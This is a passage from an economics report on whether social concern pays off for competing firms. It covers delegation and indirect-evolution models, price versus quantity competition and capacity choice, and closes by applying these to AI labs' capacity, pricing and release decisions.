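Suppose firm 2 pays 0.1 for each unit and firm 1 pays nothing. The owners then choose weights of about 0.29 for firm 1 and 0.15 for firm 2. Firm 1's share of sales rises from 58% without concern to 64%, and its profit rises from 1.9 to 2.9 times its rival's. If firm 2's unit cost reaches 1/3, it sells nothing, whereas in an ordinary Cournot duopoly it would keep selling until its cost reached 1/2 (own calculation from their formulas). Fershtman and Judd's revenue contracts also shift production towards the lower-cost firm. This makes it harder to interpret studies that find responsible firms more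 profitable, because low costs may cause both the responsibility and the profit.

### Own customers, all consumers or everyone

Consumer surplus is one of several social objectives an owner could give a manager. Königstein and Müller showed in 2001 that a firm caring only about its own customers also outperforms a pure profit-seeker. In *Why Firms Should Care for All Consumers*, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2016) let two owners choose between that narrower objective and concern for all consumers, and then choose how much weight to give the chosen objective.

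If each firm's social concern covers only its own customers, each owner responds to the other's weight with a higher one. An owner's best weight is 1/2 against a selfish rival, 2/3 against a rival with a weight of 1/2, and 3/4 against a rival with a weight of 2/3. The weights stop rising only when both reach 1, where each firm sells 1/2, the price is zero and neither firm earns anything.

The cause is how each kind of manager reacts when a rival expands. With a weight of 1/2, a manager who cares about only the firm's own customers cuts output by two thirds of a unit for each unit the rival adds. A manager who cares about all consumers cuts it by only one third, because that manager values low prices whichever firm is selling (own calculation from the best responses). Being aggressive is profitable against a manager who cuts output readily, so the first manager's rivals become more aggressive.

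If one firm cares about all consumers and the other only about its own customers, the first earns 0.0955 and the second 0.0590. If both care about all consumers, each earns 0.0856. An owner does better with the broad objective whichever objective the rival has. Buyers would be better off if both firms had the narrow one, because total output would be 1 instead of 0.781. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm call this result surprising, and it counts against ranking companies by how broad their stated concern is.

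In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Strategic Relationships*, Hino and Zennyo (2015) model owners who reward managers for a weighted average of profit and total welfare, which includes the rival's profit. Competition again leads both owners to put all the weight on welfare, and the price falls to production cost.

In the market used here, a manager who puts some weight on total welfare behaves exactly like one who puts the same weight on the firm's own customers (own calculation). When the price falls, the rival's customers gain what the rival loses, so the two cancel out in total welfare and only the gain to the firm's own customers remains. Both objectives therefore lead to a price of zero, although total welfare appears to be the most generous objective.

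The effect of committing first depends on what owners put weight on besides profit. If it is consumer surplus, the first owner to commit takes the larger share of the market, as the monopolist did when it let the newcomer in. If it is total welfare, Hino and Zennyo find that the first owner to commit chooses no social concern, because any concern would lead the rival to choose more. The follower then gives profit and welfare equal weight and earns 1/8, twice what the first mover earns.

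In *Static and Dynamic Approaches to Corporate Social Responsibility as a Strategic Tool*, Andaluz and Jarne let each owner choose a manager who maximises profit, one rewarded for profit and revenue, or one rewarded for profit and consumer surplus. Both choose the consumer-surplus contract. With costs and demand scaled to match the numbers here, each owner earns 0.0856 if both use consumer-surplus contracts and 0.08 if both use revenue contracts. If one owner uses each type, the one with the consumer-surplus contract earns 0.089 and the other earns 0.077 (own calculation from their payoffs). Both contracts make a firm more aggressive, but when both owners use the same one, the consumer-surplus contract reduces their profits less.

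### What rivals can see and what owners can undo

All of this assumes that rivals know a firm's weight and believe it will last. If firm 2 can't see firm 1's contract with its manager, it sells whatever is best against the output it expects from firm 1, and a private contract can't change that expectation. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to sell 1/2, it sells 1/4, and firm 1's owner then does best by privately telling the manager to maximise profit and sell 3/8. Firm 2 can work this out, so it never expects 1/2. The only expectations consistent with this reasoning are the Cournot ones, with each firm selling 1/3.

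Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, makes the general argument that secret contracts can't serve as commitments. The argument holds when everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and manager, such as getting the manager to work hard, and that both have the same preferences over income and effort. It is the most serious objection to delegation theory, because many pay contracts are private.

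But Katz adds that these conditions will typically fail, and that contract terms an owner needs for ordinary reasons may then commit the manager as a side effect. For example, a sales force may need commissions to work hard. Rivals who understand the trade can then expect aggressive selling without seeing the contract, because the owner couldn't remove the commissions without losing that effort.

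Fershtman and Judd defend the assumption of visible contracts differently. They argue that contracts change rarely, so managers who compete year after year will learn each other's incentives, and that every owner wants its manager's incentives to be known. The argument about learning is persuasive, but the one about what owners want is weaker, because an owner with no social concern would also want rivals to believe it had some. A firm's announcement is therefore poor evidence of its θ, and something costly to fake is better evidence.

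Even a visible contract may not last, because an owner and a manager can sign it in public and amend it in private once the rival has adjusted. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm assume that firms change their corporate culture less often than their managers, and their managers less often than their output. That seems reasonable for a charter that takes a shareholder vote to amend, but less so for a mission statement, as the phrase missing from OpenAI's later tax filings suggests.

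The assumption that a firm cannot later change its weight matters most when the firm is trying to keep newcomers out. At an entry cost of 0.05, the monopolist needs a weight of 0.44 to deter entry. If it could reset its weight after the newcomer arrived, both firms would settle on 0.219. The newcomer would then earn 0.0856 (own calculation), which is more than the entry cost, so a newcomer that expects the reset will enter.

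Fershtman and Judd raise another objection to their own model. If demand is known in advance, an owner could order the manager to produce 1/3. The rival couldn't influence that output, so it would do best by ordering 1/3 as well, and both owners would earn the Cournot profit. Because this outcome is better for both of them, they would probably reach it. Fershtman and Judd reply that real owners don't know what demand and costs will be, and need managers who can respond to events, which a fixed order would prevent. This reply has a drawback, since they also find that uncertainty about costs pushes owners back towards plain profit incentives, especially if the firms' costs don't move together. The reply also doesn't apply to the game in which owners choose θ, because demand there is certain and a fixed order would work.

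These objections all concern an owner who adopts a social purpose for the money, and they are much weaker against one who sincerely holds it. If the owner of firm 1 really values consumer surplus a third as much as profit, the owner wants to sell 1/2 when the rival sells 1/4 and has no reason to go back on that output. Firm 2 does not need to know the owner's motives, because it only has to respond to the price it sees, which firms that meet in the same market every year can do.

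Sincerity also has a drawback. A sincere firm does not choose the weight it places on social concern to maximize profit, so that weight may well be above the level at which concern stops being profitable.

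## Which objectives survive among competing firms

A firm that puts too much weight on consumers earns less than it could, and many economists would expect competition to remove it. They use the same argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, whatever their founders say they want. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version in 1953. He wrote that a business prospers and gains the means to expand if it behaves as a profit-maximiser would. Otherwise it "will tend to lose resources" and can survive only if outsiders supply more. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) opens with this passage.

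In 1950, Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* described the economy as a mechanism that selects among firms much as nature selects among organisms. This selection doesn't require anyone to aim at profit. Essential Scholars' *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) explains that even if managers decided at random, competition would remove the firms whose decisions turned out badly, and economists could still predict how the survivors behave.

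Profit plausibly decides which firms survive. But Friedman's conclusion also requires that a firm aiming at profit earns more than one aiming at something else. This is true for a wheat farmer but can be false in the duopoly, where a firm with a concern weight of 1/3 earns 1/8 against a profit-seeking rival, and a selfish firm in its place would earn 1/9. If more profitable firms spread, concern might spread with them.

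### Letting profit select the objective

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a method for studying such cases, called indirect evolution. Each player has an objective, whereas in most evolutionary models each player has a fixed action, such as an output of 1/3, and successful actions become more common. Under indirect evolution, firms choose the outputs that best serve their objectives, the outputs determine profits, and the objectives of the more profitable firms become more common. A concerned firm still tries to maximise V, but only its profit affects how many firms share its concern later. Königstein and Müller used this method in *Why firms should care for customers* (2001).

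Firms don't reproduce, so "more common" needs some interpretation. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) note in *What to Maximize If You Must* that the same equations apply if successful types take part in a larger share of business, or if people imitate whoever does well. For example, a board might copy the charter of a company that did well for a decade.

In a large population, firms meet in random pairs each period. Each pair shares a market with the price equation used so far, and each firm knows its rival's type. Some firms have a concern weight of 0.219, which two profit-minded owners would settle on, and the others seek only profit. As in the owners' game, the concerned type earns more whichever rival it meets: 0.123 instead of 0.111 against a profit-seeker, and 0.086 instead of 0.079 against a concerned firm. Its share therefore grows until every firm is concerned. Each firm then earns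 0.086, less than the 0.111 it would earn if none were concerned (own calculation).

Concerned firms take over slowly. They need about a hundred rounds to go from 1% of the population to 99% if each type's numbers grow in proportion to its profit (own calculation). If a round is a year, a change of management or a recession could easily matter more than selection.

With a weight of 1/3, a concerned firm still earns more against a profit-seeker than another profit-seeker would. But against another concerned firm it earns 3/49, or 0.0612, while a profit-seeker would earn 1/16, or 0.0625. Concern therefore raises a firm's profit when it is rare and lowers it slightly when nearly every firm has it. The two types earn the same when about 92% of firms are concerned, and the population settles there, with every firm earning 0.067 on average (own calculation). Blume and Easley quote an old warning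 from Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter that the profit ranking of decision rules may change with market conditions.

The table shows where the population ends up for other weights, if it contains only profit-seekers and firms with the weight given (own calculation).

| Weight of the concerned type | Long-run share of concerned firms | Average profit in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.219 | 100% | 0.086 |
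| 1/3 | 92% | 0.067 |
| 0.4 | 52% | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.098 |
| 0.6 or more | 0% | 0.111 |

Socially concerned firms take over completely if the weight they put on social concerns is below about 0.32, and coexist with profit-seekers if it is between 0.32 and 0.6. Above 0.6, profit-seekers drive them out, as Friedman argued would happen to firms that don't maximize profit.

These outcomes also depend on which types are present. Biologists call a type evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, no rare newcomer of another type can do better. The only stable weight in this market is 0.219, because it is the only weight that is the most profitable reply to itself. A population of profit-seekers isn't stable, since any newcomer with a weight below 0.6 does better. The mixture with 92% concerned firms isn't stable either, because a newcomer with a weight of 0.219 would earn 0.071,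 compared with 0.067 for the existing firms (own calculation). Selection therefore leads to the same weight that owners chose deliberately, even if no owner understands the game.

### What rivals have to know

Social concern gives a firm no competitive advantage if rivals can't detect it, for the same reason that a secret contract with its manager gives it none. If firms can't tell whether a rival is socially concerned, then socially concerned firms and profit-seekers face the same expected output from rivals. The profit-seeker earns more because it chooses the most profitable quantity given that output.

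In a population where every firm has a weight of 0.219, each sells 0.390 and earns 0.086. A lone profit-seeker that its rivals mistake for a concerned firm sells 0.305 and earns more, 0.093. If its rivals recognised it, they would sell 0.438 and it would earn 0.079 (own calculation). When firms cannot observe each other's objectives, selection therefore removes concern, as Friedman would expect.

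Recognition doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a firm with a weight of 1/3 enters a population of profit-seekers that sometimes mistake it for another profit-seeker, and the firm knows when they do. It earns 0.125 when they recognise it and 0.093 when they don't, so it outperforms them only if they recognise it more than 56% of the time. A firm with a weight of 0.1 needs recognition only about 16% of the time (own calculation).

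Weak concern needs less recognition because a small departure from profit-maximising barely reduces profit directly, while the rivals' reaction to it is not negligible. The direct loss is small because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Heifetz and colleagues prove this in a very general form: in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of the distortion benefits the player when opponents can see it. *When Will Payoff Maximization Survive?* (Güth and Peleg, 1997) identifies an exception, when a player's success does not depend on others. Concern only reduces a monopolist's profit, for example.

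The theorem covers spite, vanity and overconfidence as well as social concern, so it gives a reason to doubt that pure profit-seeking survives, but no reason to expect social concern to replace it. For objectives that opponents can't fully see, Heifetz and colleagues offer just an example, in which distorted objectives survive when opponents see them only in some encounters, see them with errors, or have to infer them from costly signals.

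### Premiums, costs and the number of firms

Kopel, Lamantia and Szidarovszky (2014), in *Evolutionary competition in a mixed market with socially concerned firms*, confront remarks by Friedman and his fellow Chicago economist Gary Becker, using the same objective of profit plus a share of consumer surplus. Their firms sell differentiated products and occasionally switch to whichever objective has been more profitable. Concerned firms can end up with larger market shares and higher profits if their concern isn't too strong. Depending on the strength of the concern and how much the products differ, the market ends up with both types or only one. If firms switch too readily, the shares of the two types may never settle and can fluctuate in complicated ways.

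They also find that concerned firms' long-run survival depends crucially on buyers paying a premium for their products. In the examples above, by contrast, concerned firms thrive with identical goods and a single price. The results probably differ because rivals in those examples recognize a firm's concern and produce less in response. In their model, each firm responds to the quantity it expects in the market as a whole, so a single firm's concern does not make its rivals cut output, and the firm must make up the lost profit another way. In the linear market, a firm with a weight of 1/3 that meets an unsuspecting profit-seeker would need its buyers to pay about 0.056 more per unit to match the selfish profit of 1/9 (own calculation). That is a sixth of the Cournot price, which is a large premium for a physically identical product.

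Kopel and Lamantia (2018), in *The persistence of social strategies under increasing competitive pressure*, apply indirect evolution to markets with any number of firms. They find that if social concern raises the cost of each unit, a social objective survives best with an intermediate number of firms. They find the same pattern when they ask which groups of concerned firms are stable, meaning that members don't want to leave and outsiders don't want to join. If many firms adopt the costlier objective, total welfare may be lower than if all firms sought only profit.

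The linear market can show how such a pattern might arise. Suppose a concerned firm enters a population of profit-seekers, who recognise it, and has the most profitable weight for its situation. The table gives the highest extra cost per unit the firm could bear and still earn as much as a profit-seeker (own calculation).

| Firms in each market | Highest extra cost a concerned firm can bear |
|---|---|
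| 2 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 0.014 |

With one rival, the concerned firm has little output to displace. With 49 rivals, the price is already so close to zero that even a small extra cost uses up the margin. Five firms is the best number here, though this will vary with the shape of demand.

Later models mostly replace consumer surplus with environmental concern. *Green Consumers and the Transition to Sustainable Production* (Aissa and Tampieri, 2025) studies a duopoly in which boards appoint either profit-seeking managers or managers who take account of their firm's pollution, depending on which type was expected to earn more in the previous period. Some buyers pay extra for the cleaner firm's goods. As the number of these buyers grows, so does the number of cleaner firms. Profits rise as cleaner firms spread, whereas in the linear market profits fall as concern spreads.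 Welfare first falls and then recovers, because firms have the most market power when the industry is about evenly mixed, which hurts consumers. The paper also describes two models from 2023 without such buyers, in which both types coexist in the long run under an emissions tax, purely because concern gives a strategic advantage. *The persistence of environmental and social strategies under emission permits* (Iannucci and Tampieri) extends the approach to firms that need permits to pollute.

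### Earning more, or earning more than the rival

In the random-pairs examples, a firm gains nothing by hurting its current rival, which is one among thousands. Selection there depends on absolute profit, the total a type earns across all its encounters. But recognition is hard to explain among strangers who meet once, and easy to explain among a few firms that face each other every year. In a market with so few firms, a firm can outperform its rivals by earning more or by making them earn less.

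Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that market power undermines Friedman's argument. A firm may give up some profit in a way that hurts its profit-maximising competitors even more. This reduces its own chances of survival but leaves it more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful", although the firm need not bear anyone ill will.

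In the duopoly, if both firms sell 1/3 and one raises its output to 0.4, its profit falls from 0.111 to 0.107, but its rival's falls to 0.089, leaving the expanding firm ahead. If the rival copies it, both earn 0.08, and whichever firm expands next again earns more than the other (own calculation). Vega-Redondo (1997) proved in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that if Cournot firms with the same costs usually copy the most profitable firm's last output, and very occasionally choose one at random, the market spends nearly all its time at the perfectly competitive (Walrasian) outcome. In this duopoly, that outcome is a price of zero.

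Selection on relative profit also favours much stronger concern than selection on absolute profit does. If only the lead over the rival counts, each firm does better with a higher weight than its rival's until both reach 1/2 and the price falls to zero. A firm with a weight of 0.8 dies out in the random pairs, but in a single market with one profit-seeker it earns far more than its rival, so it is the firm that others would copy. The concerned firm's lead doesn't depend on the rival knowing whom it is facing. A firm with a weight of 1/3 that meets an unsuspecting profit-seeker earns less than a selfish firm would, but its profit of 0.093 still exceeds the rival's 0.067 (own calculation).

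A lead over the rival can turn into higher profit if firms have fixed costs. Suppose staying in the market costs each firm 0.05 a period. A profit-seeker whose rival has a weight of 0.8 earns 0.008 before this cost, so it eventually leaves. The concerned firm then sells 0.833 alone at a price of 0.167 and earns 0.139 before the fixed cost, more than either firm would earn in a selfish duopoly (own calculation). The higher profit may not last if another firm enters.

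*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2008) shows that a tiny difference in fixed costs is enough to break Vega-Redondo's imitation result. A firm with slightly lower fixed costs may remain the most profitable after moving away from the Walrasian output, so others copy its mistakes, and over time the firms drift together through every possible output level.

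They then tested this with 45 students in London, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds. Students could choose outputs from 20, which maximised joint profit, to 40, at which the price was zero. The Cournot output was 30. The students didn't know the profit formula, but after each round they saw what the others had chosen and earned. Average output was 34.1 with equal fixed costs and 34.7 with unequal ones. In both cases, profits were about 40% below the Cournot level and the most common choice was 40. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying to beat one another instead of imitating, since fixed costs don't affect which output gives the biggest lead. In another experiment, Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that imitation attracted their subjects only at first. So seeing rivals' results can make competition harsher, but neither experiment included an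 objective that could spread from firm to firm, and students playing for small sums may enjoy winning more than a board of directors would.

### Growing by raising capital

Firms don't reproduce, and many grow by reinvesting their earnings or persuading investors to fund them rather than by being copied. This is a serious objection to all the population models, because the source of the money determines which kind of profit matters.

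Blume and Easley first consider firms that can grow only out of retained earnings, and find that Friedman's claim mostly holds. Between two equally patient owners, if one maximises profit and consistently earns a better return, the other's firm shrinks to nothing. But the firms in their model are too small to influence prices, so none can gain by making a rival retreat. In the duopoly, retained earnings would favour the concerned firm, because it has more to reinvest than its profit-seeking rival. When firms compete for the same buyers and grow out of retained earnings, selection is therefore much closer to selection on relative profit than to selection in the random pairs.

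Outside investors can put their money in any market, so they compare a firm's profit with profits elsewhere, not just with its rival's. A firm with a weight of 0.8 makes less than a selfish duopolist in a similar market, and an investor who wants only returns would choose the selfish duopolist, even if the concerned firm was earning far more than its own rival. The need for outside capital therefore favours firms with high absolute profit, and a firm that needs new money every year probably can't keep a weight much above the profitable range unless its investors share its aims.

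Some investors will fund a firm that earns less than its rivals, and others may misjudge its prospects. Friedman allowed for this exception when he mentioned outside resources, and Blume and Easley show that it is a large one. In their model with capital markets, selection acts on investors, and firms grow or shrink with the wealth of the people who fund them. In one example, an investor always puts an eighth of his wealth into a technology that produces 20% less than an available alternative. A second investor correctly forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. Those forecasts are wrong as long as the first investor is in the market, so the second divides money badly between the good technologies. The second investor's share of wealth approaches 100% only if it starts above 99.94%.

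Blume and Easley conclude that unprofitable firms can stay in business through continual injections of outside money. They chose the numbers in their examples to make this point. In those examples, an investor who could forecast correctly regardless of what others did would eventually win, but Blume and Easley consider that too much to expect of anyone.

A firm with that kind of backing can keep any concern weight, even if it loses money every year as a result. A nonprofit hospital is safer still in one respect, because it has no shareholders who could move their money to a more profitable rival. The survival of such firms is weak evidence on whether concern is profitable, and models of selection by profit don't describe them. Blume and Easley also cite work by Dutta and Radner on firms whose profits are uncertain. The decisions that give such a firm the best chance of surviving differ from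 those that maximise its expected profit, so even a firm with no social aims may have to choose between survival and profit.

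## When firms compete on price instead of quantity

So far the concerned firm has gained because its rival sold less. When firms compete on price, as two cafés on the same street do, the rival instead responds to a lower price by lowering its own. In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices at the same time and buyers decide how much to buy from each. A firm that cares about consumers charges less, its rival does too, and both earn less.

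If the goods are identical, everyone buys from the cheaper firm, and each firm undercuts the other until the price reaches the production cost. Profits are then zero even if neither firm has any social concern. Comparing price and quantity competition therefore requires goods that differ a little, like two brands of coffee.

### The same concern in two markets

Suppose the price of each firm's good depends mostly on its own sales and half as much on its rival's:

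p₁ = 1 − q₁ − ½q₂, and p₂ = 1 − q₂ − ½q₁.

Production still costs nothing, and consumer surplus is now ½(q₁² + q₁q₂ + q₂²). Firm 1 has a concern weight of 0.1, and firm 2 has a weight of 0. The numbers in this example were calculated for this report.

Start with quantities. Two profit-seekers would each sell 0.4 at a price of 0.4 and earn 0.16. An extra unit from firm 1 lowers its own price by one unit and firm 2's by half a unit, so buyers gain q₁ + ½q₂. Firm 1 counts a tenth of that gain and expands until

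p₁ + 0.1 × (q₁ + ½q₂) = q₁, which gives q₁ = (1 − 0.45q₂) / 1.9.

Firm 2's best response is q₂ = (1 − ½q₁)/2. If firm 2 kept selling 0.4, firm 1 would sell 0.432 and its profit would fall to 0.1590. But firm 2 cuts back to 0.392, and firm 1 sells 0.434 and earns 0.1607.

For prices, the same demand has to be turned around, so that sales depend on prices:

q₁ = (2 − 4p₁ + 2p₂) / 3.

Lowering the price by one small step now brings firm 1 4/3 steps of extra sales, each worth p₁, and costs it q₁ on the sales it already makes. Two profit-seekers settle at a price of 1/3, sell 0.444 each and earn 0.1481. A concerned firm 1 counts a tenth of what its customers gain from the cut, so it lowers its price until

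(4/3) × p₁ = 0.9 × q₁, which gives p₁ = 0.9 × (1 + p₂) / 3.8.

Firm 2's best response is p₂ = (1 + p₁)/4, so it lowers its price when firm 1 does. If firm 2 held its price at 1/3, firm 1 would charge 0.316 and earn 0.1477. Instead, firm 2 cuts its price to 0.329 and firm 1 charges 0.315. Firm 1 then earns 0.1467 and firm 2 earns 0.1440.

| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Consumer surplus |
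|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, no concern | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.240 |
| Quantities, firm 1 has θ = 0.1 | 0.371 | 0.392 | 0.1607 | 0.1534 | 0.256 |
| Prices, no concern | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.1481 | 0.1481 | 0.296 |
| Prices, firm 1 has θ = 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.329 | 0.1467 | 0.1440 | 0.307 |

In both markets, firm 1 would lose a little if its rival didn't react. The rival's reaction more than offsets this loss when firms choose quantities, but more than triples it when they choose prices. A smaller weight doesn't help under price competition, because the direct loss shrinks faster than the loss from the rival's price cut.

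Firm 1 still earns more than firm 2 under price competition. If other companies copy the more profitable firm, social concern could spread even in a market where it lowers every firm's profit.

### How similar the products are

In the example, a rival's sales affect a firm's price half as much as its own do. This ratio, γ, can range from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm model two profit-minded owners who choose their firms' concern weights, and find that the weights fall as the products become more different. Firms selling unrelated goods are each monopolists and adopt no concern. The table gives some values, calculated for this report from their formulas.

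| γ | Weight each owner chooses (quantities) | Profit per firm | Profit per firm without concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.0856 | 0.1111 |
| 0.75 | 0.148 | 0.1194 | 0.1322 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.1554 | 0.1600 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.1968 | 0.1975 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The prisoner's dilemma shrinks quickly. With identical goods it costs each owner 23% of profit, and at γ = 0.5 only about 3%.

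When the firms compete on price, both owners choose a weight of zero at every value of γ. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm explain that rivals take a commitment to sell more as a commitment to charge less, but the owner needs to commit to charging more. They don't allow weights below zero. Without that limit, an owner facing a profit-seeker at γ = 0.5 would want a weight of −1/7, which means a manager who puts a negative value on customers' gains. That firm would earn 0.1488 instead of 0.1481, and its rival would earn even more, 0.1535 (own calculation).

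Hirose, Lee and Matsumura find the reverse for firms that commit to a cap on their emissions. A cap restrains competition, so individual firms adopt one voluntarily when they compete on price. When they compete on quantity, only an industry association that maximises joint profit would adopt one.

Concern could still pay under price competition if buyers would pay extra for a responsible firm's product.

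### Printers, ink and networks

Complements such as printers and ink have a negative γ in the demand equation. Ohnishi (2023), in *Why firms should care for consumers*, studies two firms that sell complements and compete in quantities, with γ = −0.5 and a shared weight θ. Each firm's profit rises with the weight, from 0.444 at θ = 0 to 0.5 at θ = 1. If the owners chose their weights separately, each would ignore the benefit to the other firm, so they would choose a weight of only 0.219 and earn 0.461 each (own calculation from Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's formulas).

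Makers of complements that compete on price don't adopt concern, although both would earn more if they adopted it together. With γ = −0.5, a printer maker and an ink maker that seek only profit each charge 0.6 and earn 0.48. If the printer maker adopts a weight of 0.1, it lowers its price to 0.566. Printers sell better, so people want more ink, and the ink maker raises its price to 0.608. The printer maker's profit falls to 0.475 while the ink maker's rises to 0.494. A shared weight of 1/3 would raise both profits to 0.5, but neither owner would adopt it alone (own calculation). By contrast, two quantity-setters who sell rival goods both adopt concern and earn less as a result.

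Network effects work more like complements. In the model of Fanti and Buccella, firms choose quantities and the price is

a − Q + n × (the total sales buyers expect),

where a sets the size of the market and n, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the network effect. Buyers' expectations turn out to be right. Both owners adopt concern, as they would without the network effect, but above an n of about 0.74 both also earn more than two profit-seekers would. With a = 1 and n = 0.8, each earns 0.588 instead of 0.510 (own calculation from their formulas). The gain depends on buyers valuing the users of both firms' products. If each firm's product were worth more only when that firm had more users, one firm's growth would do nothing to help its rival. Fanti and Buccella leave price competition to later work.

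### When demand isn't a straight line

The rival's retreat in quantity competition depends on the shape of the demand curve. For two firms with identical goods and equal weights, Planer-Friedrich and Sahm give the condition

(1 − θ) × p′ + (1 − 2θ) × Q × p″ < 0.

Here p′ is the slope of the demand curve, and p″ measures how that slope changes. The slope is negative because selling more requires a lower price. If p″ is zero, the curve is a straight line and the condition always holds for θ below 1. If p″ is positive, the curve flattens as more is sold.

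When firm 1 sells another unit, the price firm 2 gets for each additional unit falls, which is a reason for firm 2 to sell less. But if the demand curve flattens as output rises, firm 2's extra units now lower the price by less than before, which is a reason to sell more. Concern is profitable only if the first effect is larger, so the curve mustn't flatten too quickly. For weights up to 1/2, this condition is easier to meet than the standard one, p′ + Q × p″ < 0, which economists call Hahn's condition.

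Even so, the published condition is stricter than it needs to be. The second effect depends on firm 2's own output, which is half of Q, so the curvature term should count only half as much (own calculation). The correction matters when demand has constant elasticity. If a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 2%, a firm with a small weight fails the published condition, but its rival still cuts output. If the same rise cuts sales by less than 1%, the rival expands output, and a slightly concerned quantity-setter is in the same position as the café.

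### Firms that choose how to compete

Firms may be able to choose whether to compete on price or quantity. A firm with a quantity contract fixes how much it will sell and takes whatever price results. A firm with a price contract fixes its price and serves everyone who wants to buy at that price. Singh and Vives showed in 1984 that two profit-seeking firms selling substitute goods both choose quantity contracts.

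This is because a firm's choice of contract changes how hard its rival competes. If firm 2 commits to a price, firm 1 can win customers from it with a small price cut, so firm 1 competes hard. If firm 2 commits to a quantity, its price falls when firm 1 cuts its own, so firm 1 wins fewer customers and has less reason to cut.

Kopel (2015), in *Price and Quantity Contracts in a Mixed Duopoly*, finds that when one firm is socially concerned, price and quantity contracts may coexist, and price competition may leave society worse off than quantity competition. Matsumura and Ogawa (2016), in *Corporate social responsibility and endogenous competition structure*, find that firms compete on price when their concern weights are very unequal and on quantity when the weights are nearly equal.

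The coffee-like market with γ = 0.5 shows how this can happen. When firm 2 fixes its quantity, extra output from firm 1 lowers both firms' prices, so a concerned firm 1 expands partly to help firm 2's customers. When firm 2 fixes its price, firm 1 can't help those customers and has less reason to expand. At θ = 0.1 this difference hardly matters, and both firms choose quantities. At θ = 0.5 both choose prices, and firm 2 earns 0.1235 instead of the 0.1210 it would earn if both chose quantities (own calculation).

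*Endogenous Market Structure with Upstream Corporate Social Responsibility* (Masuyama and Mizuno, 2025) studies a single socially concerned supplier that sells an input to two profit-seeking firms. The supplier could be an AI lab whose model two software companies build into their products. If the supplier cares enough about final consumers, it charges less for the input when the two firms compete on price than when they compete on quantity. The saving is large enough that both firms prefer to compete on price.

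This result holds only if the supplier cares strongly about consumers. At γ = 0.5, it must value a dollar of consumer surplus at about $1.38 of profit (own calculation from their formulas). The result disappears if the supplier cares about total welfare instead of consumer surplus.

### Capacity first, prices later

Bertrand's model may not describe a market well even when firms set prices, as almost all do. The best-known reason comes from a 1983 model by David Kreps and José Scheinkman, in which two firms first choose how much capacity to build, then see each other's capacity and set prices. The outcome is the same as in Cournot competition.

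The market used in earlier sections, with identical goods and price = 1 − Q, shows why. Suppose two firms have each built a capacity of 1/3. If both charge 1/3, they sell everything they can make, so a firm that cuts its price gains no sales. If one firm raises its price to p, the other still sells 1/3, which leaves 2/3 − p buyers. The first firm then earns p × (2/3 − p), which is largest at p = 1/3 (own calculation). So neither firm changes its price, and the capacities they built have already determined the outcome.

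Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere objected in 1986 that this result depends on the keenest buyers getting the cheaper goods. If the cheaper firm serves buyers at random instead, half of those willing to pay at least 1/2 are left unserved when it runs out. The other firm can charge them 1/2, sell 1/4 and earn 1/8, more than the Cournot 1/9 (own calculation), so the price of 1/3 doesn't hold.

Social concern can affect firms' choice of capacity as it does their choice of quantity, provided that capacity is expensive to build. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 0.3 and the price is 1.3 − Q, so that profits match the earlier example. A firm with a weight of 1/3 builds 1/2, its profit-seeking rival builds 1/4, and both sell all they can produce at a price of 0.55. The concerned firm would not raise its price slightly, because it would gain 0.50 on its existing sales for every 0.55 it lost from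 selling less.

If capacity were free, the price at which both firms sold all they could produce would be only 0.25. Firm 1 would rather charge more and leave some of its capacity idle, even after counting its customers' loss (own calculation). The rival would expect that and build more capacity.

A useful test of which model fits a real market is whether price or quantity is slower and more expensive to change, and whether firms usually run near capacity. Cement makers and airlines seem closer to Cournot, because changing a plant or a fleet takes years. E-book sellers are closer to Bertrand, because they can supply another copy at once for almost nothing.

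### What AI labs can change quickly

AI labs plan data centres years ahead, and they or their suppliers pay for the hardware before it earns anything. Labs can change prices or subscribers' request limits in a day, so they seem to choose capacity first and prices later. If so, a lab that builds more because it wants to serve more people should lead its rivals to build less.

Kreps and Scheinkman's model fits AI labs only loosely, because its firms face a hard limit on sales, while a lab can sell more without building more capacity. A lab uses similar chips to develop new models and to answer customers' requests, so it can serve more customers by shifting some chips away from research. Engineers also keep finding ways to serve more requests with the same hardware.

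Whether labs compete on price also depends on how busy their hardware is. When customers want more than the labs can serve, a lower price brings in no extra revenue, and each lab's earnings depend on how much it can supply. When chips are idle, any lab can profit by undercutting the others, who can respond within days. Both could happen at once, with a queue for the newest model and a price war over older ones that many developers find interchangeable. Models that anyone can download make price competition more likely, because any company with the hardware can sell access to them.

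A lab that cares about its users would probably give more away. A generous free service is a price of zero, which rivals can match the same day, but it also uses computing capacity, which they can't add that quickly. I expect the price effect to dominate when computing power is plentiful and the capacity effect to dominate when it's scarce.

 

Seeing all the labs expand at once wouldn't settle which model is right, because growing demand could lead them all to build even if each one's expansion made the others a little more cautious. Better evidence would come from an event that hit a single lab, such as a delayed power connection. If its rivals then expanded their plans, capacities would be strategic substitutes, and if they scaled back, capacities would be strategic complements.

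Release dates don't fit the price or quantity model of competition. A lab can postpone a launch at a day's notice, but it can't release an AI model it hasn't finished training, so the date depends on research effort from months before. Whether rivals speed up or slow down in response to that effort depends on how the race works, and their response may differ from the one they would have when competing for sales.

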